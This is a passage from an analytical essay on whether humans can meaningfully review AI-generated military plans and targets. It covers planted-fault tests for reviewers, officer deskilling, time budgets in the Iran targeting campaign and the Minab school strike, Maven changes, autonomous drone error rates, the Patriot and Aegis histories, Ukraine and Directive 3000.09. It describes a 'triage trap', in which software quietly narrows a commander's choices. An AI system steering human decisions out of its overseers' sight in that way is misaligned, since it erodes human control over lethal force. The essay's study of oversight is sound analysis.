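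The wording is better than CSET's in that it covers people who approve the use of AI as well as people who operate it, so a general who approves its use needs training too. But it is very loose. It sets no course length and requires no exam, so a government could argue that a 45-minute course is enough.

Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, November 2025) cites it as a sign that governments recognise automation bias as a problem. But the declaration has no legal force, and no inspector checks whether a country has trained anyone, so an endorsement is weak evidence of what happens in that country's headquarters.

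Kahn, who co-wrote the West Point study, thinks armed forces could still manage these risks better than companies do, because they have unusual control over their users. An army can order people to train, then test them and bar them from using a system until they pass. That seems right, and it makes the lack of a test in the published schemes harder to excuse.

### A test with planted errors

A useful test would give reviewers plans in which examiners had hidden a known number of mistakes. Airports already test security screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

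For AI-generated plans, it could work like this:

1. The examiners collect drafts from past exercises and have specialists confirm that they are sound.
2. They put a fault into some of the drafts and leave the evidence for it where a careful reviewer could find it. A target entry might date from 2017, for instance, while a newer satellite image sits in a separate system.
3. Reviewers work with their normal tools and time limits. They approve or reject each plan and write down why. A person who rejects the plan with the old target entry because they dislike the route hasn't found the fault.
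4. The examiners count how many faults each reviewer missed and how many sound plans they rejected.
5. Each reviewer also drafts some plans without any AI, so that the examiners can see whether the underlying skill is still there.

The faults in a test should include impossible plans, unsuitable weapons, false data and misread purposes, and some should be omissions. A test made up of fuel calculations would reward reviewers for work that a second program can do better.

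Good training already teaches people when to leave a machine alone, and counting needless rejections tests that skill. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

To combine the two counts into one score, examiners can use the costs from the earlier comparison. With $p$ as the share of bad plans, $d$ the share of them caught, $f$ the share of sound plans rejected, $H$ the harm from a bad plan and $R$ the cost of a needless rejection, a reviewer's value per plan, leaving out time, is

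$$V = p\,d\,H - (1-p)\,f\,R$$

With the same invented values as before, 5 percent of plans are bad, a bad plan does 100 points of harm and a needless rejection does 10. Captain A catches 90 percent of the bad plans but rejects 30 percent of the sound ones. Captain B catches 70 percent and rejects 5 percent. A scores about 1.7 and B about 3.0, so B is the better reviewer. Someone who rejected every plan would catch every bad plan but score −4.5.

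If a bad plan does 1,000 points of harm, reviewer A scores 42 and reviewer B scores about 35. A headquarters might therefore want A to check targets in a city and B to check supply runs. This is a reason to set separate standards for different jobs, as CSET suggests, rather than one pass mark for everyone.

The test also has to be long enough to distinguish strong reviewers from weak ones. If it contains ten faults and reviewers must find eight, someone who normally catches half of all faults would still pass about one time in 18, which is tolerable. But someone who normally catches 80 percent would fail about one time in three. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 27, each of these wrong results would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

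A test with forty faults has to be long if few of the plans are bad. If 3 percent are bad, as with the best software in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial, and each bad plan has one fault, the reviewer has to read more than 1,300 plans. At ten minutes each, that takes over five working weeks. Examiners can reduce the number of plans to about 130 by making 30 percent of them bad, but reviewers will then expect faults and look harder than they would on an ordinary day. Such a test can show whether reviewers are able to find mistakes, but not whether they still look for them after a month of good plans.

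Examiners could test reviewers by slipping an occasional fault into routine work over a year. This is riskier than similar testing at an airport, because a planted fault that everyone missed could end up in an order. Somebody outside the review would have to keep a list of the faults and remove them before approval. Peacetime exercises are a safer place to start, and the unconfirmed Maven draft provides for a separate training copy with invented data.

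People may also disagree about the answer key. In MA-Bench, the language model test described earlier, four qualified planners often disagreed about whether the same brief met a requirement. Examiners would probably use only faults that nobody could dispute, such as a tanker with too little fuel. Reviewers' scores would then overstate how well they handle doubtful cases, where judgement matters most. A central collection of real incidents, of the kind CSET proposes, would help by giving examiners mistakes that people had missed.

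Failing a qualification test also needs to have consequences. If a major fails but keeps approving target lists because nobody else is free that night, the test has only recorded the problem. A headquarters that bars people who fail will need spare reviewers, and it may make the uncomfortable but useful discovery that it has few.

### Losing the skill to judge a plan

Officers learn to judge plans mainly by making them. A lieutenant drafts a refuelling schedule, for example, and remembers the mistake a major finds in it. If software writes the draft, the lieutenant doesn't make that mistake or learn from it. Guthrie calls this lost effort the "productive struggle" and argues that armies should protect the habit of hard thinking as deliberately as they protect their troops. He gives no measurements to support this, and armed forces have published little that would test it.

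The best-known measurements come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. The centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

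The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the software caused the drop, even experts can lose some of their alertness within a few months.

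That is a large assumption. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the workload. They adjusted for some differences between patients but couldn't rule out others, and they studied only nineteen doctors. The result also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because it leaves out the examinations in which doctors used the software. And spotting a growth on a video is a different skill from noticing that a plan would strand a friendly brigade. It depends on moment-to-moment attention, which may fade faster than knowledge of how to plan a campaign, and perhaps return faster too.

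The study probably leaves out the more serious problem for armed forces, which is that a lieutenant who joins in 2027 may never learn to plan without software. All the doctors had learned to examine patients by themselves before the software arrived, so the study concerns losing a skill rather than never acquiring it.

The effect would be slow and easy to miss. Suppose a headquarters has 12 officers who learned to plan by hand, and each year two of them are replaced by officers who have only ever approved the software's drafts. After six years, none of the 12 will be left. For much of that time, the headquarters will seem to be doing well, because the older officers will catch the serious mistakes. A trial held in the first year would test reviewers trained under the old system, and could badly overestimate how well those trained under the new one will perform.

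Some loss of skill does no harm. Few officers can still navigate by the stars, and autopilots do much of the routine work of flying. If software became reliable enough, armies could let some planning skills go too. But a headquarters that still requires a reviewer has decided that its software isn't that reliable, so it needs people with the skill that the software stops them from practising. Communications also fail in war, and a staff may have to plan without the software for days.

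Software could also help junior officers learn faster. Novices at the Army's staff college applied doctrine more deeply with AI in the wargame described earlier, and a program could easily give a lieutenant a hundred practice problems with immediate feedback. Officers who start from the machine's plan may learn only to edit, so the benefit depends largely on whether they draft their own first. Doing so gives them practice in planning, and comparing the two versions shows them alternatives.

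Armies could reserve a fixed share of planning for people. Lieutenants might draft one plan in ten by hand, and they would qualify as reviewers only after a senior officer had accepted a certain number of those plans. This would take time that the software was supposed to save, and as long as the Pentagon judges its AI projects by speed, a unit that spends an afternoon a week drafting by hand will look slower than one that doesn't.

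## Can reviewers keep up with the speed and number of AI plans?

Reviewers can keep up with a few AI-generated plans, but not with everything the software can produce. Software drafts a plan in about a second, so reviewers spend nearly all the remaining time checking. Checking a single plan is probably quicker than writing it, but a headquarters with ten plans or a thousand targets has to multiply the time each check takes by that number.

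### Ten plans at two minutes each

In DASH-2, the Air Force trial described earlier, staff wrote three courses of action (COAs) in about 16 minutes and software generated ten in roughly eight seconds. If we assume each check takes two minutes, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff spent writing their three, while checking three takes six minutes. The software saves time if the reviewer checks seven or fewer drafts, or three or fewer if each check takes five minutes.

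This comparison slightly favours the staff because it leaves out the time someone should spend checking their plans. Adding two minutes for each of the three plans brings the manual total to 22 minutes and the break-even point to 11 drafts. But two minutes is only enough to read a plan and see whether it makes sense. In the earlier example of a plan with 100 claims, the reviewer needed five minutes to trace each claim, so tracing them all would take more than eight hours.

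A headquarters rarely needs to read all ten. Suppose 70 percent of drafts are viable, as with one company's tool in DASH-2, and that one draft's failure makes another's no more likely. A reviewer who stops at the first sound draft will read 1.4 on average, which takes about three minutes. The chance that at least one of the first three is sound is

$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$$

so the other seven add less than three percentage points. In practice the drafts may all fail together, because they rely on the same wrong record. The commander may also want several sound plans to choose from. Even so, reading the fourth draft is often a worse use of time than reading the first one properly.

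### A thousand targets in three days

Targets are harder for reviewers to keep up with than plans. A commander picks only one course of action but may intend to strike every target on a list, so reviewers can't stop at the first good target.

As an illustration, suppose 20 reviewers work 12 hours a day for three days on 1,000 targets:

$$\frac{20 \times 12 \times 3 \times 60}{1000} \approx 43 \text{ minutes per target}$$

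If each target goes through five successive reviews of equal length, each review gets under nine minutes.

Some of these inputs come from reporting on the Iran war. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in "a matter of days", according to The New Indian Express, which also lists the five kinds of reviewer. The three days, the 12-hour shifts, the 20 reviewers and the equal division are assumptions. Twenty was roughly the size of the targeting cell in the Army's exercises with Maven, not a figure from the war. The result depends heavily on these assumptions:

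| Assumption | Minutes per target | Minutes for each of five reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, one day | 14 | 3 |
| 20 reviewers, three days | 43 | 9 |
| 20 reviewers, seven days | 101 | 20 |
| 100 reviewers, three days | 216 | 43 |

An essayist in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get only 86 seconds per decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes, and it would equal the review time only if reviewers checked the targets one after another during the bombing. Military experts told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers would have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand, and several people can do that at once.

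According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. At that rate of about 340 a day, the same 20 reviewers would have had 42 minutes for each target, but only by working 12-hour shifts for more than five weeks without a day off.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that planning has become far quicker. In a clip included in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. This is a vendor's boast, and it covers planning rather than review. But if it is even roughly right, a 43-minute review takes more than eight times as long as the planning, and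 a commander in a hurry will try to shorten the review.

### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, none of whom represented the Pentagon.

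Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval may not amount to control. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston discussed what a person needs besides the authority to approve: enough time, the right information and the ability to challenge the software.

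Hegseth gave the Pentagon's public answer to a Senate committee in the spring: "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (quoted in Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Lyngaas writes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain. Hegseth's statement would be true whether an officer had nine minutes or nine seconds for a target, so it doesn't answer the witnesses.

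The War on the Rocks essayist thinks Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also use AI at full speed, so they should redesign oversight before they fully integrate the software. The essayist accepts that this will probably mean trusting the technology more than governments now find comfortable. In return, the systems must keep records that investigators can follow. After an American strike in Kabul in 2021 hit the wrong target, a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can reconstruct how a program chose a target, the next headquarters can't learn from the mistake.

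### Spending more time on the gravest plans

A headquarters could spend the most time reviewing the plans where a mistake would do the most harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, made a similar point about autonomous weapons in May 2026. He told senators that there would be "different risk levels" and that policy had to account for them, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

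In the example of 1,000 targets, reviewers could spend half their time on the 100 ranked riskiest. Each of those would get about three and a half hours, and each of the other 900 would get 24 minutes. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets have a seriously wrong record, and reviewers catch 80 percent of such errors in the long review, 50 percent in the 43 minutes that an equal division allows, and 30 percent in 24 minutes. With an equal division, they catch 10 of the 20. If the ranking puts 15 of the 20 among the riskiest 100, they catch 13 or 14. But if the ranking does no better than chance, it puts only two there, and reviewers catch seven, fewer than with an equal division.

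Minab shows how the ranking could go wrong. Software that estimated civilian harm from the database would have treated the school as a Guard facility inside a military compound, and could easily have put it among the 900. A better ranking would also consider the age of the record and the distance to the nearest civilian building. The images used for Minab were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, so a rule based on age would have moved the school up the list even if no one knew it was a school.

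### Limiting the number of plans

A commander could also tell staff to request no more than three COAs, which would keep the review well below the break-even point. Little is lost if the software would otherwise produce near-copies of one idea. But the software then selects which three plans people see. The War on the Rocks essayist calls a similar danger the "triage trap", in which a program quietly determines the commander's choices by sorting them beforehand. If the program discards every slow but safe plan, the reviewer will see three sound but risky ones and have no reason to object. Someone should occasionally read a random sample of the rejected plans, even though this takes some of the time saved.

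With targets, a limit means striking fewer of them or finding more reviewers. Suppose the headquarters requires two hours of review for each target. The 20 reviewers have 720 hours between them, enough for 360 targets. To cover all 1,000, the headquarters would need 56 reviewers. Working this out before a war shows political leaders what an "overwhelming" first day requires. During a war, a commander who is short of reviewers can evade the limit by counting the time a file is open on somebody's screen as review.

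### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell military buildings from civilian ones. One source told Bloomberg that the new tools look for factors that "would disqualify a target", Hindustan Times reports. The military also added more public information to its targeting and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

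Albergotti's experts said that reviewers who noticed an anomaly commonly sent the target for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. At Minab, people with outdated information had little reason to suspect anything, so they may never have asked for one. Running the comparison on every target first would reverse the usual order and find changes that nobody suspects. Some targeting experts also want an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder.

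False alarms could overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 targets have wrong records, and that the software flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound ones. It raises 116 flags, of which 18 are correct. At two hours each, people need 232 hours to examine them, about a third of the time available. If the software flags 40 percent of the sound targets, it raises 410 flags, which take 820 hours to examine, more than the reviewers have. Old records alone could produce that many flags. The Decoder notes that some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

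People can also ignore correct warnings. The Pentagon's systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated before the war, and senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, three sources told CNN. Two of them said the commanders acted for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If it is true, the people who approved the Minab strike may have had less excuse than the reviewers who trusted the record, because a warning that a record is old is a reason to check it, even if it doesn't show that the building is now a school.

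The new version of Maven may have the same problem, because it can't remove a target or correct the official databases. An analyst who sees a flag must still persuade someone to act on it. If nobody corrects the database, the same error can reappear in another target list or another war. An unflagged target may also look safer to strike than it is. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the old Maven to catch outdated intelligence, and they would have more reason to expect that of the new one.

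The War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI as a "red team", a group whose job is to attack a plan. The AI would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while staff were still working on it. This could raise objections that a tired officer would miss. But someone has to read those objections, and a model that criticises its own plan may miss the same problems it missed when drafting it.

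### A second reviewer with other sources

The earlier calculations on shared records showed why one reviewer with separate information can be worth more than five without it. The history of the Minab record supports this, since more reviews evidently didn't help. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that American intelligence reviewed the same building several more times after the analyst's 2019 note, but nobody updated the targeting database. A useful second reviewer would start with new images and public sources, try to identify the building before reading its database entry, and have the power to correct that entry.

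American doctrine already includes a similar check, an optional process called target vetting that reviews the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Making vetting compulsory would be a simple reform in principle.

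A second review would need staff, however. On the same assumptions as before, a civilian-harm team of ten would have had about 22 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. After the cuts, the one person left at Central Command would have had about two minutes for each. Shanahan, the retired general who worked on Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. A headquarters could use the ranking to send the second reviewer only the gravest or oldest targets, as long as the ranking didn't depend entirely on the database.

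Sources that seem separate can also share an origin. If a commercial map copied its label from a government list, the second reviewer will find that the two agree, but this doesn't confirm that the label is correct. If the two reviewers disagree an hour before take-off, someone has to decide whose view prevails. A rule that delays the attack until they agree would protect the school, but an enemy could also use it to protect a real headquarters by putting up a false website.

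### Deciding in advance what people must judge

Governments could list the judgements that only people may make and let software do more of the rest. A program might check fuel and flight times without a person repeating the sums, but a person would have to decide whether the expected harm to civilians was acceptable. Experts cited by Lyngaas would never hand that decision to AI. Reviewers would gain time by leaving machines the work they do well.

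A War on the Rocks essay uses the example of an enemy commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths to show what would be left for people to decide. A strike on his compound would be lawful, but the compound is close to an important cultural site, and he is talking to a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he will go. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser on whether it would be wise. Calculation can't settle the second question, because someone has to weigh a military gain against a chance of peace.

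Listing the judgements reserved for people is easier than preventing software from effectively making them. If the software estimates that a strike will kill no civilians, the officer who decides whether the harm is acceptable has almost nothing to decide. At Minab, reserving that judgement for a person would have achieved little, because the record did not show that children were there. The list would also have to include deciding what the building is. The essayist expects the limits to move as AI improves, though not equally for every kind of judgement.

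### When delay costs lives

Delaying a strike for review can also lead to deaths. Suppose a drone finds what appears to be a rocket launcher. If it is one, it will fire on a town in 20 minutes and kill ten people on average. There is a 2 percent chance that it is a lorry with three civilians in it. Striking at once would kill an average of 0.06 civilians, while a 20-minute review would lead to an average of 9.8 deaths in the town. A five-minute check would still leave time to strike, so the example supports a shorter review rather than none. If a defender has only 90 seconds to hit a missile after its launch, nobody can review a plan. The next section covers weapons that act at that speed.

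The argument is much weaker for a building. A naval headquarters will usually be in the same place next week, and nobody may die because of an extra day of checking. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Guard complex at Minab would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance and probably taken from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts could have checked it properly long before the war.

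Commanders can fairly answer that an opening attack depends on surprise. Ships that survive the first night can put to sea, and surviving missiles can kill American sailors. But surprise doesn't matter equally for all 1,000 targets. A commander could strike the launchers and the well-checked sites first and leave doubtful buildings for the second day.

Advocates of AI targeting also argue that it reduces harm by making strikes more accurate, which would make it easier to accept less review. The Somalia figures described earlier are hard to interpret, but they do not support this claim, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

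The broader argument for speed is that an enemy who reviews less will win. The War on the Rocks essayist accepts that the West must match its opponents' capabilities, but argues that restraint keeps alliances together and voters willing to support a war. Nobody has measured whether that benefit outweighs the time lost to review.

Armed forces can avoid part of the choice by doing more of the work in peacetime. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could spend two hours on each of 20,000 targets in a year, which is more targets than American forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war. Records would go out of date again, so each target would still need a quick search for recent changes before a strike. That search would only have to cover a few months, because the peacetime review should already have found older changes, such as a school that had been there for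 nine years.

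## What changes when the plan goes straight to lethal autonomous weapons?

A reviewer of an ordinary plan judges one proposal, such as an attack on a particular warehouse at 03:00. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, so the person who releases them has to judge in advance every attack they may make within a set area, time and class of target. That person needs to know how often the weapons mistake civilians for targets and how many civilians they are likely to encounter. American policy allows this kind of advance approval, though armed forces have had trouble with it even in air defence, where they have used it longest.

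### Two hundred vehicles on a coast road

In a variation on the earlier coast road example, again with invented figures, the commander still wants to stop ammunition trucks, but the planning agent now drafts an order for a swarm of armed drones to attack any military truck on that stretch of road between 02:00 and 06:00. An officer approves the order, and the software sends it straight to the drones.

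Suppose 200 civilian vehicles use the road in those four hours, and the drones have a 1 percent chance of mistaking each one for a military truck. On average they will make 200 × 0.01 = 2 wrongful attacks. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The officer could have checked every line of the order and found nothing false. The drones will choose the targets later, so there is no warehouse record to look up. In the river plan from the first section, officers validated the target, released the weapon and could sometimes recall it. Here the drones' software validates the targets, and the officer makes their last decision before anyone knows what the drones will find.

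A manufacturer could truthfully describe these drones as 99 percent accurate on civilian vehicles. If ten military trucks come down the road and the drones recognise nine, they will make eleven attacks on average, two of them (18 percent) on civilians. If only one military truck comes, more than two thirds of the attacks will be on civilians. Whether the weapon is acceptable can therefore depend on how much of the traffic is military.

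### What the approver has to know

Two numbers matter most: the weapon's error rate and the count of civilians it will encounter.

| Civilian vehicles | Chance of mistaking each one | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 86% |

An approver can't change the weapon's error rate on the night, but can often reduce the number of vehicles it encounters. Cutting the window from four hours to one would reduce that number from 200 to 50 if traffic is steady. Choosing the hour takes someone who knows the road, including whether the relief agency moves its flour after dark. If a new weapon makes a tenth as many errors per encounter but the approver releases it where there are ten times as many civilians, the expected number of civilians hit by mistake stays the same.

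The error rate has to be measured in large tests. Suppose the commander will accept a 5 percent chance of any wrongful attack among the 200 vehicles. The drones may then misidentify no more than about one civilian vehicle in 3,900. To be 95 percent confident that the drones meet that standard, testers would have to see them identify roughly 11,700 civilian vehicles without a mistake. A test on 300 vehicles with no mistakes is still compatible with an error rate of 1 percent, and therefore with the 87 percent chance above.

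The tests also have to match the conditions where the weapons will be used. An error rate measured in a desert at noon is a poor guide to how the software will perform on a wet coast road at night, where an enemy may paint army trucks to look like bread vans. So the approver should ask which vehicles the testers used, in what light and weather, and whether anyone tried to fool the software.

Mistakes may also come in clusters, since every drone runs the same program. For example, the software might identify ordinary cars perfectly but mistake every water tanker for a fuel truck. If there are no tankers on nine nights in ten and 20 on the tenth, the average is still two wrongful attacks a night, but all 20 happen on the same night. An approver can guard against this by limiting how many attacks the drones may make before someone looks at the results.

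People would not necessarily do better. A pilot who misidentified 2 percent of the vehicles would make four wrongful attacks instead of two. A fair comparison is between using the autonomous weapons and the best available alternative, and one alternative is not to attack any vehicles on the road that night.

### Patriot crews and the aircraft they didn't mean to shoot down

Armed forces already approve attacks in advance when they defend against missiles. The best-documented failures involve the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and killed three people.

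John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the system has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley's early studies found its rules too "brittle" to handle ambiguous objects there.

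The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to direct each step of the interception. Hawley writes that the Army was confident after the war, reduced the crews' training and experience, and relied on automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, and an investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

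According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first loss came on 22 March, two days into the invasion. A crew mistook a British Tornado jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and shot it down.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer directing the battalion's fire told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only meant to prepare. But because Patriot was still in automatic mode, making the launchers ready allowed them to fire, and one did. The interceptor searched for the false missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

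That officer unintentionally authorised an attack through a safeguard his superiors had added. Something similar could happen when a planning system is connected to weapons, so approvers have to know exactly what their approval will trigger. An officer might mark a draft "approved" so that the supply staff can start work, unaware that this also activates the drones.

### Was it the training?

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. It also recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unjust because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He concludes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

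Hawley wants crews to accept that the system makes mistakes and to learn from experience when to trust it. He wants long, practical training built around difficult cases. He also wants developers to stop setting all the requirements at the start, because users discover a system's real faults only after it reaches them.

He is less hopeful about training than this list suggests. People are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and he writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for such a job. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017 the Army had begun teaching crews to question the system's classifications and had added oversight to firing decisions. But it had not made the training much longer, and crews in tests of new software still made the same sort of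 mistake.

Others put less of the blame on the crews. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with Patriot's displays, software and operating rules. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the Army couldn't have prevented the malfunction by improving its culture and structure, because the cause was a gap between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. This argument overlaps with Hawley's third demand. If it is right, the person who approves the weapon's use needs a way to get the software corrected, and better training won't make up for not having one.

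### How the Navy used a similar system

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships. The two can do nearly the same things. Both can identify an object in the air, recommend an attack, or fire by themselves while a person watches.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the machine. The Navy relied more on human judgment. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an object, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned them that the equipment that recognises friendly aircraft might well be faulty.

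CSET also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft, so requiring human authorisation did not prevent those attacks.

The Navy's approach has failed as well. In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft and shown it climbing, but the crew disregarded the identification and reported that the aircraft was descending. CSET concludes that an armed service can push its crews towards trusting the machine or towards doubting it, and that either can end badly under stress.

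The comparison shows that the same hardware can leave people with quite different amounts of control. An approver who reads only the technical specification will miss this, so approvers should also ask how the crew trains and which mode it uses by default. The comparison can't show which policy is safer, because ships and land batteries face different threats and there have been too few accidents to calculate a rate.

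### Jamming, numbers and fatigue in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine still have a person somewhere in the decision, but the war has worn away at that arrangement in several ways.

Jamming most directly takes the operator out of the decision. When Russia blocks the radio link, the operator can't see through the drone's camera or tell it to attack. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when this happens. A less drastic answer is for the operator to pick the target while the link still works and let software steer the last stretch. The Cipher Brief reports that autonomy in Ukraine is mostly used for this sort of work, such as final guidance and navigation through jamming. The operator still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack if a child climbs out of the targeted vehicle.

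A high volume of targets weakens human authorisation even when the communications link holds. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour around the clock. With ten analysts always on duty, each would have a little over eight minutes per target, and with only two, each would have less than two minutes.

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) points out that drone pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and cause errors. Suppose someone had to authorise each attack on the coast road and rejected 80 percent of the wrongful ones. The expected number of wrongful attacks would fall from two to 0.4, and the chance of at least one from 87 to 33 percent. If the same person rejected only 20 percent at the end of a long shift, the chance would rise back to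 80 percent, even though, according to the order, a human would still have authorised every attack.

Ukraine's leaders also want more autonomy because drone operators are dying. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, and that many front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants operators off the battlefield.

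That argument is strong, but it supports operating weapons from a distance more than it supports removing the human decision. Fedorov's near-term aim is to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, and in late 2025 soldiers in safe places used armed ground robots to hold positions for 45 days. Full autonomy becomes necessary only where the control link fails or where one operator would have to run too many machines. Given Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, though, both situations are common.

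Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is an easier case, because the drones it attacks are uncrewed and on their way to kill people. The main danger, which Patriot crews also faced, is hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft that is in the wrong place.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The Pentagon's rules for lethal autonomous weapons date from 2012, when Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop.

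The directive sets no minimum level of human judgment. The US government explained in a paper for the 2018 UN talks that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment over force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides where, when and against what to release the drones has exercised judgment in this sense. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so requiring that intervention would have banned the weapons the directive was meant to regulate.

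What it does require is a good deal of work before the release. As set out by the Department of Defense, autonomous weapons must:

- function as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to defeat them;
- complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator;
- have controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

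After the software changes, testers must check again that safety features still work. The armed services must provide training, and review it from time to time, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do. This training comes close to what the approver on the coast road needs. But the directive doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, a minimum number of tests, or how a commander should estimate the traffic.

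Certain weapons must also pass a senior review. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before it enters service, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need". A law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI rules.

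It is hard to judge how much the review has mattered. After the 2023 update, Breaking Defense quoted an earlier Pentagon statement that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had waived the review. Later statements were vaguer. The directive also exempts several kinds of weapons from the review, including human-supervised defences against incoming missiles.

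A planning agent on its own falls outside the directive. If its plans go straight to the drones, however, it is arguably part of the weapon, and the weapon's tests should cover the agent's errors. For example, a drone that correctly recognises trucks will still attack the wrong ones if the agent sends it to the wrong road.

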